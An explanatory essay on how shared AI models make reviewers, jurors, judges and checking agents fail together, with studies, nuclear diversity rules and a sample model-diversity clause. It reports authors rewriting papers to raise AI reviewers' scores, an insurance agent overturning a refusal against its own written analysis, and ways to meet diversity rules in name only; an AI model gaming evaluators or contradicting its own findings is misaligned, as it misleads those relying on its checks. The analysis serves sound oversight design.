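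### Whether AI reviewers agree too much

Baumann and colleagues scored the similarity of the reviews with the same kind of software that Jiang and colleagues used to compare models' answers. Across different ICLR papers, average similarity was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The gap is small, and the comparison pools many models and ways of using them.

The gap was wider when the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers. Two AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for human reviews. GPT-5.1 used the phrase "if not, can you comment on" in its reviews of 13.3% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the actual ICLR reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Every AI reviewer had the same instructions, which exaggerates the effect, and similarly worded reviews can contain different criticisms.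 But the gap grew when they compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so standard phrases in the summaries don't explain it.

The AI reviewers also gave higher scores than people did. On a ten-point scale, the average score was 4.3 from people, 6.1 from Claude and 7.3 from GPT-5.1. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores.

Part of the agreement between the AI reviewers probably comes from shared preferences rather than from recognising good papers that people misjudge. If quality were the only thing that all the scores had in common, the correlation between two human reviewers would be about 0.15² / 0.49, or 0.05, so people would hardly agree at all. They do somewhat better than that. In a 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference, about half the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers.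 At a conference that accepts a quarter of its papers, random decisions would have changed the result for three-quarters of them. The sample has only 60 papers, though, so the true correlation between AI and human scores could be nearly 0.4, and quality alone could then explain the pattern.

Human scores also predicted the conference's decisions better. Among 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. This comparison favours the human scores, because ICLR papers had about four reviews each and most were not AI-generated, so the human average usually combined more reviews.

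### Three reviews from one model

Suppose each reviewer overlooks a serious flaw in a paper half the time. Three independent reviewers all overlook it in 12.5% of cases. If the three reviews come from one model, share a single judgment 80% of the time and are otherwise independent, all three overlook it in 42.5% of cases, so the second and third reviews add little. The editor is also less likely to be warned by disagreement between the reviews, and three matching reviews look like a well-supported verdict.

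The copying is sometimes obvious. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes two Italian researchers who received two identical reviews from an international journal. They concluded that both reviewers had used the same AI and complained to the editor, who set the reviews aside and looked for new reviewers.

An editor would usually have to look across many papers to tell that reviewers shared a model. The scores for each paper would be closer together than is normal for the journal, the average would probably be higher, and the reviews would raise the same objections. But different scores don't prove that the reviews are independent. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score every time for only 56.5% of the papers. Three reviews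 from one model can therefore differ by chance and still overlook the same flaw.

When reviewers share a model, authors can also tailor their papers to that one model. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite the 60 papers to earn higher scores from AI reviewers, without any new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, and each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Conference rules prohibit hidden text, but they may allow this kind of rewriting if the author discloses using AI to improve the writing.

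Even honest use of AI can reduce what a reviewer adds. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML used a Google tool to give authors private feedback on about 4,500 papers. Authors can improve their papers by correcting the mistakes the tool finds, but a reviewer who then consults the same model will learn little, because most of the remaining flaws are ones the model overlooked.

### What the official trials found

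In 2025, ICLR tried a cautious approach in which software commented on reviews only after people had written them, which preserved the reviewers' first judgments. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews, and judges who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised ones more informative.

The AAAI conference went further for its 2026 meeting and gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, in addition to at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system checked each paper in five stages, including one for the correctness of the mathematics and one for the quality of the evaluation, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It cost less than $1 per paper.

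In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee them, 46.6% agreed that the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% had changed their evaluation because of the AI review.

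Those opinions suggest that the AI and the human reviewers made partly different mistakes, although the people who chose to answer the survey may not be typical. One system reviewed every paper, so a blind spot could affect all of its reviews, just as it could affect every result if a national screening programme used a single product. But the harm would be limited while people still wrote the other reviews and made the decisions.

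The organisers of the ICML experiment took papers whose authors accepted limited AI use and moved a random tenth of them to reviewers who were banned from using AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were nearly identical. Reviews were about 7% longer where the rules allowed some AI.

If reviewers' errors became more correlated, they would cancel out less when each paper's scores were averaged, so the papers' average scores should vary more even if the overall average stayed the same. In the Kim, Deng and colleagues data, the standard deviation of the papers' averages was 0.74 under the ban and 0.72 under the looser rule, which shows no sign of extra correlation. This is weak evidence, because some reviewers in both groups used AI and neither rule allowed them to ask it for a verdict. A 2026 NeurIPS trial should provide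 better evidence, since it randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help.

### One AI reviewer among people

Human reviewers could use help. They are unpaid and short of time, and those in one field often have the same training and admire the same kinds of work. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw researchers had planted, while GPT-4 could identify some such flaws.

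Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* covers a stronger claim by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University. They compared 134 human reviews with Claude Opus's reviews of the same papers. GPT-5.5 judged the pairs and preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors ranked ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. GPT-5.5's preference deserves less weight than the editors', because one language model may favour another's style.

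The political scientist Musgrave argues in *The Machine Starts* that King and Worthington's paper overclaims. He also sees a risk that instructions written for AI reviewers would lock in whatever views dominate a field at the time. King and Worthington themselves warn that AI could make science more uniform.

Their comparison shows which of two reviews reads better, but an editor needs to know what another review adds to the ones they already have. Baumann and colleagues answer that human biases are spread over many people and partly cancel, whereas a model repeats its bias on every paper. That objection is much stronger against replacing all the reviewers than against adding one AI review to two human ones. An editor can keep most of the benefit by collecting the human reviews first and leaving the AI's score out of the average.

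### Language models as jurors

Researchers have also used language models to simulate juries. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) is modelled on the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades eleven others to acquit. The most common outcome was a hung jury. The agent playing the dissenter argued much as the character does in the film, but the others did not change their minds. Only Meta's Llama-4-Scout produced a verdict, and its jurors did influence one another.

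Estornell and Liu predicted the opposite, that similar models in a debate would drift towards the majority. The film's fixed characters may have made the agents less likely to change their positions. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to expect a group of agents to correct a juror's mistake by argument.

In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), researchers gave simulated jurors different backgrounds and showed them controversial criminal cases. The jurors tended to keep their first impressions, and their ideology or affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. A defendant's statement could help or hurt. Legal psychologists have found similar patterns in people. But the simulation left out cross-examination, facial expressions and body language. The results may also change when developers update their models.

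A simulated jury can help a lawyer find out which arguments fail. Its vote is poor evidence of how a real jury would split, because researchers choose the jurors' characters. Twelve characters played by one model may disagree about politics but all misunderstand the same forensic test.

Shared judgment also weakens the unanimity rule for juries. Suppose the prosecution's case is weak, and each juror has a 20% chance of noticing the problem. If twelve jurors judge independently, at least one notices it 93% of the time. This falls to 64% if all twelve share one judgment in 40% of cases and judge independently in the rest, and to 20% if they always share one judgment. The jurors' interests would also be less independent, because a government that chose the model and wrote the characters would in effect choose the jury.

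### Appeals when everyone uses the same model

An appeal gives the losing side a second decision by people who took no part in the first. In many legal systems the appeal court works mainly from the first court's record and the points the parties raise. It can correct a misreading of the law if a lawyer points it out or a judge notices it.

Judges have begun to use AI for parts of this work. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, with 30% of judges reporting that they used AI for it and 39.8% that others in their chambers did. Fewer than a quarter of the judges contacted replied, and only six of those who did were appeal judges, so the survey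 can't show whether trial and appeal courts rely on the same tools.

Some judges use AI closer to the decision itself. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* covers a report on early adopters, some of whom use it to summarise long filings or draft written work. Others are exploring it for jury instructions and questions for hearings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that a federal judge blamed an intern's use of AI for errors in an opinion and banned the technology in his chambers.

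An invented precedent is fairly easy to catch because the other side can look for it and fail to find it, but an omission is harder to catch. For example, in a dispute over a late delivery, one letter in a 400-page file might show that the buyer agreed to a new date. The seller's lawyer, the trial judge's clerk and the appeal judge's clerk each ask a tool for a summary, and all three tools run on the same model. If all three summaries leave out the letter, the lawyer doesn't raise it, the trial judge doesn't mention it and the appeal judge has no reason to look for it.

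Suppose each of the three would miss the letter 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three miss it in 0.8% of cases. If the shared model keeps all of them from seeing it in 10% of cases, all three miss it in 10.1% of cases, by the common-shock formula. The seller's lawyer has a strong incentive to find the letter, but that helps only if she reads beyond the summary. Lawyers and judges used the same legal databases before AI, but they each chose what to read from the search results, whereas part of that selection has already been made in a summary.

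Arbitration offers even less protection because the parties usually give up the right to a full appeal. If all three arbitrators rely on one model's summary and it contains an error, there is usually no later full review to catch it. One remedy is for each arbitrator to read the original documents on the disputed point before reading any summary.

### A test on insurance appeals

Seck's case-by-case results from testing his system on insurance appeals also show which kinds of case each design got wrong. The correct decision could be to overturn the insurer's refusal to approve medical treatment, uphold it, approve part of the treatment or send the case back because of a procedural fault. Seck compared his system with two standard designs, one that reasons and acts step by step and one that writes a plan first. The table counts the correct decisions in his results.

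| Correct decision | Cases | Step-by-step agent | Plan-first agent | Seck's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturn the refusal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Send the case back | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Approve part | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Uphold the refusal | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 11 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Each total is one lower than the score Seck reports, because his headline figures don't match his list of cases. The difference doesn't change the ranking.

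The two standard designs overturned eight and nine of the 11 refusals, although only three should have been overturned. On one case, the plan-first agent correctly found in its written analysis that the patient did not meet the criteria, but still overturned the refusal. Both designs were wrong on six cases, and they gave the same wrong answer on five of them. If they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers, they would be expected to match on two. An insurer that used one design to check the other would have seen agreement on most of the mistakes.

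All three systems made the same mistake on one case, in which a patient qualified for treatment of one section of the spine but not the next. Seck's system sent that case to a person before the decision took effect because its reasoning had twice failed an internal challenge. The standard designs did not flag their errors.

An insurer that tested these agents only on wrongful refusals would have given both full marks, so its test should also include refusals that an appeal ought to uphold. Seck tested the appeal stage alone, so his results don't show whether an agent would defer to a refusal that its own model had drafted. To find out, the insurer could adapt the earlier test for payment approval and give the agent each faulty refusal twice, once in a letter drafted by its own model and once in a letter written by a person. If the agent corrects fewer of the letters from its own model, the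 first decision and the appeal need different models or a human reader.

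## Writing a model-diversity requirement

A company that wants its payment agent and its approval agent to fail separately has to write that requirement into a contract or internal policy, in terms that someone can check. Nuclear regulators have faced the same drafting problem since 1969, when the US Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to look for single causes that could disable several safety systems at once.

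### How nuclear rules ask for difference

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, still applies design rules from 1971. The rule on protection systems requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical". The stricter rule on controlling the nuclear reaction requires two independent systems "of different design principles", one of which must use control rods, so an inspector can easily see whether a reactor complies. Both rules appear in the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), a guide for staff who review reactor designs.

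Digital controls made the vaguer wording a problem, because one programming error can stop every channel that runs the same program. Preckshot's 1994 *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* lists six ways in which two systems can differ (design, equipment, function, the people who build them, the signals they measure and their software), but it does not specify how much difference is enough. Reactor operators who tried to follow it usually concluded that using different people was the option least likely to leave the regulator's approval in doubt. That is weak protection, because different people can make the same programming mistakes, as Knight and Leveson found with students at two universities.

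### Scoring a reactor design

In 2010 Oak Ridge National Laboratory published a scoring worksheet for the NRC, known as NUREG/CR-7007. It splits equipment into two headings, which makes seven, and lists 25 kinds of difference under them. A design earns points in three steps:

1. Under each heading, the more effective kinds of difference earn more. Where there are four kinds, they earn 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.
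2. The points under each heading are multiplied by a weight, which reflects how often 15 existing designs and expert proposals used that heading.
3. The total is divided by 2.71, the average total of those 15. A result of 1 or more passes.

The weight is

weight = uses of the heading's kinds across the 15 designs / (15 × number of kinds that one design can combine)

For example, the 15 designs used the four kinds of manufacturer difference a total of 15 times, so the weight of the manufacturer heading is 15 / (15 × 4) = 0.25.

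In Oak Ridge's worked example, a reactor's protection system runs on microprocessors. The operator finds that a software fault during a large pipe break could push the reactor past its safety limits, so it adds a backup that uses analog electronics from another company and detects the break by a different signal.

| Heading | Weight | Protection system alone | Analog backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 1.000 | 0 | 0.667 |
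| Manufacturer | 0.250 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Processing equipment | 0.644 | 0 | 0.451 |
| Function | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| Designers and testers | 0.683 | 0 | 0.478 |
| Signals | 0.867 | 0.722 | 0.434 |
| Logic | 0.733 | 0.293 | 0.733 |
| Total | | 1.52 | 3.46 |
| Score | | 0.56 | 1.28 |

More than half of the backup's points come automatically, because the worksheet assumes that a switch to analog technology also brings different designers, testers, equipment and logic. Without those credits the backup would score 0.57 and fail. Oak Ridge tells designers to remove any credit that doesn't hold in their case. A similar worksheet for AI would go wrong if it assumed that different vendors meant different training data or a different base model. The leaked Mistral model, for example, was derived from Llama 2.

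Buying the same equipment design from another manufacturer adds only 0.05 points under that heading, less than 2% of what a design needs to pass. Using two AI products from different companies that run on the same base model closely resembles this case. But the weights reflect how often engineers chose each kind of difference, on the assumption that they chose what worked. They don't measure how many failures each kind prevented.

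The pass mark has a similar weakness because it is an average, so some of the designs used to set it must score below it. The NRC's guide warns that nobody has benchmarked the method and that a score should never be the only reason for accepting a design.

IEC 61508, the standard for safety-critical electronics, also uses a checklist. Engineers earn points for measures such as separating components and using different designs, and a higher total lets them assume a smaller beta factor. A company shouldn't use the resulting values for AI, because Ghanem and Al-Bander's rough figure for AI judges was about nine times the highest value they cite for backups with a different design.

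### Different technologies and different versions

Oak Ridge sorted the designs it studied into three families. Some combined different technologies, such as analog and digital. Others used different approaches within one technology. For example, Finland's Olkiluoto 3 reactor backs up microprocessors with programmable chips. The least diverse family used two types of microprocessor, and most of its examples outside the nuclear industry were aircraft flight controls.

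The researchers did not use the Airbus and Boeing aircraft they surveyed to set the weights. They explained that size and weight limit what an aircraft can carry, and that the industry relied on mature development processes instead of diversity. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives the more general rule that engineers use more diversity when the uncertainty or the consequences of failure are greater.

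Using two language models from different developers is most like using two types of microprocessor. Pairing a language model with a fixed software rule, or with a person, is closer to combining analog and digital equipment.

The NRC's guide now relies on conditions instead of a score. A reviewer can accept diversity as a remedy if a design meets all five:

- Each part can perform the safety function without the other.
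- The parts don't depend on common components and aren't open to the same failures.
- They share no power supply, memory or communications whose failure could cause harm, and no engineering or maintenance tools that could affect both.
- Each part is reliable in the conditions in which the plant would need it.
- The operator regularly checks that each part still works.

The condition on tools is easy to overlook with AI. A company might buy two unrelated models but write both sets of instructions from one template, or grade both models with the same faulty software.

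The guide also scales the analysis to the danger, so an operator must analyse a system that shuts down the reactor more rigorously than the one that cools the control room. Instead of adding diversity, an operator can rule out hidden faults by testing a device with every possible combination of inputs, though this is impossible for a model that reads invoices. The operator can also show that the plant would tolerate a joint failure. In 2023 the Commission agreed to let operators use risk estimates to justify less diversity. A company can similarly limit the damage from two agents failing together by holding large payments for two days and capping the daily total.

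### What AI regulators and insurers asked for in 2026

Financial regulators have described the problem in more detail than any remedy for it. The warnings in the FCA's Mills review and in the minutes of the Bank of England and FCA's consortium are not rules. Under the FRC's guidance, a model may review its own work if it is given different instructions for the review. Ghanem proposes that a sufficiently different model should review AI-written code, which is closer to a requirement but has no legal force.

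*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) describes the recommendations of the Zurich and University of St. Gallen study that questioned the value of using several suppliers. The study separates concentration, where many organisations depend on one provider, from correlation, where systems with no common provider fail in similar ways. It recommends that companies map their dependencies beyond direct suppliers, assign accountability, limit what AI may do, and test whether they can override it or switch to an alternative. None of these recommendations requires two different models to check each other, but a company that can switch to an alternative already has access to the second model that such a check would need.

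Insurers may end up enforcing parts of a model-diversity requirement. The study treats higher premiums, new exclusions and tougher demands for documentation as early signs that AI risks are becoming hard to manage. If insurers asked for records of model lineage, companies would have a reason to collect them before regulators required it.

Who can impose a model-diversity requirement depends on who controls the agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that share a set of rules, and agents that meet on the open internet. A company can choose the models for its own agents. An auditor and its client need a common rule or a contract, and on the open internet nobody can impose the requirement.

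### What a requirement can demand

| Requirement | Evidence | Main cost | How to comply in name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different vendors | Weak, since Bhardwaj and colleagues found no consistent benefit beyond that of a different model | A second contract | Buy a product that runs on the first vendor's model |
| Different lineages | Better, since failures became less closely linked in all six of their comparisons | Fewer models to choose from | Accept a supplier's vague statement |
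| A ceiling on measured joint errors | Direct, if the test cases resemble real ones | Several hundred labelled cases | Test on easy cases |
| Different evidence | Strong where a record settles the question | Collecting and protecting the record | Let the checked agent edit the record |
| A person or a fixed rule | Good against known tricks, but people often follow the AI | Staff time and upkeep | Have the person read only a model's summary |
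| Retesting after each update | Indirect, since old results don't cover a new version | Repeated tests and slower updates | Retest one agent without the other |

A rule requiring different vendors is the easiest to audit because two invoices prove compliance. A rule requiring different model lineages is closer to the cause of shared errors, but it usually depends on what suppliers disclose. A limit on how often the models fail together can be applied without knowing why they do.

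That ceiling should not apply to the error correlation itself. Suppose the payment agent misses 10% of false invoices, and the company is choosing between two approval agents:

| Approval agent | Misses | Error correlation with the payment agent | False invoices that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 40%, including everything the payment agent misses | 0.41 | 10% |
| Careful | 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% |

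A ceiling of 0.45 would reject the careful agent and accept the careless one, even though it catches none of the payment agent's misses. This is because two agents with very different miss rates cannot have a high correlation, even if one misses everything the other misses. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that correlation and similar measures reversed the order of their experimental conditions, and found the same on two other systems that ran the models. A supplier could therefore meet a correlation ceiling by offering a worse model.

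The ceiling should apply to the share of false invoices that both agents approve. The clause should also limit false alarms, because an agent that rejects every invoice never misses a false one. It should require the company to count these joint misses directly, without adjusting for how hard each invoice was.

Suppliers may offer a calculated reliability figure instead. Multiplying the agents' separate success rates assumes that they fail independently. Fitting a statistical model of how their failures depend on each other can be worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that more data can narrow the interval around the wrong answer, so they calculated a guaranteed minimum from the measured joint results instead. For four agents working in sequence, the minimum rose from 24.6% to 41.2% when they used 14 joint measurements instead of 10.

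Retesting has a precedent in nuclear safety. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) advised that an operator must redo the safety evaluation if new digital components could invalidate the assumption that a plant's parts are independent. Changing the base model can likewise invalidate the assumption that a payment check is independent.

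### A sample clause

The following clause covers a company whose payment agent prepares transfers and whose approval agent checks them. The numbers are illustrative.

1. This clause covers every payment above $10,000 and every payment to a new or changed bank account.
2. The approval agent runs on a different base model from the payment agent. Each supplier states in writing which base model it uses and which other models' outputs it trained on. If a supplier refuses, the company treats the two agents as sharing a model.
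3. Before the agents go live, both read 400 false invoices that their suppliers have never seen. No more than 12 may pass both agents, and the approval agent must reject at least half of those that the payment agent passed.
4. Of 1,000 honest invoices, the two agents together may hold up no more than 120.
5. Ordinary software compares each account number with a record that neither agent can edit. A mismatch stops the payment, whatever the agents decide.
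6. For a new or changed account, a named employee confirms the details with the payee, using a telephone number already on file, and records the result before seeing either agent's verdict.
7. Nobody who instructs the payment agent may change the approval agent's instructions or overrule the employee.
8. Suppliers give 30 days' notice of any change of model. The company repeats the tests in items 3 and 4 before the new version goes live, and every six months in any case, and replaces at least 100 of the false invoices each time.
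9. The company may use one base model for both agents if that pair passes the tests and no pair with different models did as well. It keeps the results of every pair it tried.

If no more than 12 of 400 false invoices get past both agents, the company can be 95% confident that the true share is below 5%. A pair that lets 2% through would pass this test about 94% of the time. The pair in the running example, which lets 4.6% through, would pass less than 10% of the time.

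A company could still defeat the test by trying many pairs. If it tested ten that each let 4.6% through, there would probably be about a 50% chance that at least one passed by luck. The company should therefore test the pair it chooses on a second set of invoices. It should also fix the number of test cases in advance. If it checks the results after each batch and stops as soon as they look good, an ordinary confidence interval will be too optimistic. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a method that stays valid no matter when the tester stops.

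Item 4 allows for two agents that each wrongly hold up 5% of honest invoices. If their errors were independent, together they would hold up about 98 of every 1,000 honest invoices.

The main cost is labour. If an employee needs 15 minutes to write and check each false invoice, the first set takes 100 hours. A company that makes few large payments might do better to skip the approval agent and keep items 5, 6 and 7.

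### The case against requiring different models

A rule that demands a different model can force a company to use a worse one. Suppose a company runs two agents on the same strong model. Each misses 10% of false invoices, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, so 6.4% get past both. The only model with a different lineage misses 30%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the strong model's. If the company uses it for the approval agent, 7.1% get past both, and it will probably raise more false alarms too. Item 9 is meant for this case. Nogueira and colleagues' programs had the same problem, since no mixture of models beat the best single one.

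The problem is more common because few strong models are available. Three developers dominate the business market, but a panel of three models that also had to differ from the agent it checks would need four lineages. If every bank complied by choosing the same two leading models, each bank's check would be more diverse, but the banks would still share the same weaknesses.

Using one model everywhere also has benefits, such as giving two people with identical claims the same decision. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg found that in markets where firms choose among applicants, monoculture can help applicants find a suitable match but makes outcomes more variable for high-risk individuals.

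If two firms each make offers to half of all applicants using the same scores, half of the applicants get both offers and can choose between them, while the other half get none. If the firms score independently, a quarter get both offers, half get one and a quarter get none. Monoculture therefore helps applicants whom the shared score rates highly but gives those it underrates no second chance.

These benefits matter more in hiring or lending than in a check. An approval agent is there to provide a second chance to catch a false invoice, so a shared score defeats its purpose.

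### Why separate firms can choose the same model and lose by it

The main opposing argument comes from Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who formalised monoculture in 2021. They showed that when each firm adopts the shared algorithm that looks best for it, their errors become correlated, and the overall result can be worse than if they had all used less accurate but independent judgment.

In a simple example, two firms hire from a long list with one outstanding candidate, and chance decides which firm picks first. A shared algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, but its second choice is no better than any other name on the list. Each firm's own recruiters rank the candidate first 50% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiters and of the algorithm.

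| Method | Firm A hires the candidate | Firm B hires the candidate | Either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| A uses the algorithm, B uses recruiters | 52.5% | 32.5% | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 35% | 70% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance, compared with 37.5% if neither had adopted it. When the algorithm's first choice is wrong, the second firm works from the same wrong list.

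The result depends on the accuracy rates. If the recruiters were right only 40% of the time, at least one firm would succeed in 64% of cases without the algorithm, and both firms would be better off sharing it.

The mixed row in the table has the best result, but neither firm can arrange it alone. A company that chooses both its payment agent and its approval agent can pick the mixture itself, so it needs someone to review the two purchases together more than it needs a regulator. The case for an outside rule is strongest for an auditor and its client, whose position is more like that of the two firms. Each may sensibly buy the most accurate model on the market, and neither has a reason to consider what the other bought.

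### Several models from one set of training data

Suppliers could meet a diversity requirement by training several models on the same data. Cohen and colleagues found that whether such models fail together depends on why a single model fails on a given case.

Sometimes models fail together because of gaps in their shared training data. If a type of forged invoice makes up 1 in 1,000 examples, a training set of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing none, and any number of models trained on that set may then miss the type. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 invoices and 1% with about 4,600. Cohen and colleagues proved that for some problems of this kind, no training method can avoid the need for more data. For these problems, each tenfold cut in the chance of a joint failure requires about the same number of additional examples.

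Other errors come from random choices in training, such as the model's starting point, and training again on the same data with new random choices can help. Cohen and colleagues proved this for "replicable" methods, which usually produce the same model from different samples as long as the random choices stay the same. If the random choices matter more than the sample, each new set of choices gives another chance to get a case right, and the probability that every model fails shrinks exponentially as the supplier trains more of them. This works only on cases that a single model would usually get right.

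If a supplier cares only about how often two models are both wrong across all cases, it can split one dataset in half and train a model on each half. In the ideal case where some rule of the kind being learned is always right, the guaranteed limit on these joint errors is lower than the limit on errors for one model trained on all the data.

The theorems cover simple yes-or-no classifiers, and no customer can retrain a foundation model to apply them. A company that fine-tunes its own approval agent can still use the distinction by repeating the fine-tuning with several random starts and comparing which false invoices each version misses. Combining the versions may catch more if their misses differ. If every version misses the same invoices, another version won't help, and the company should look for more examples of that fraud or a base model that already recognises it.
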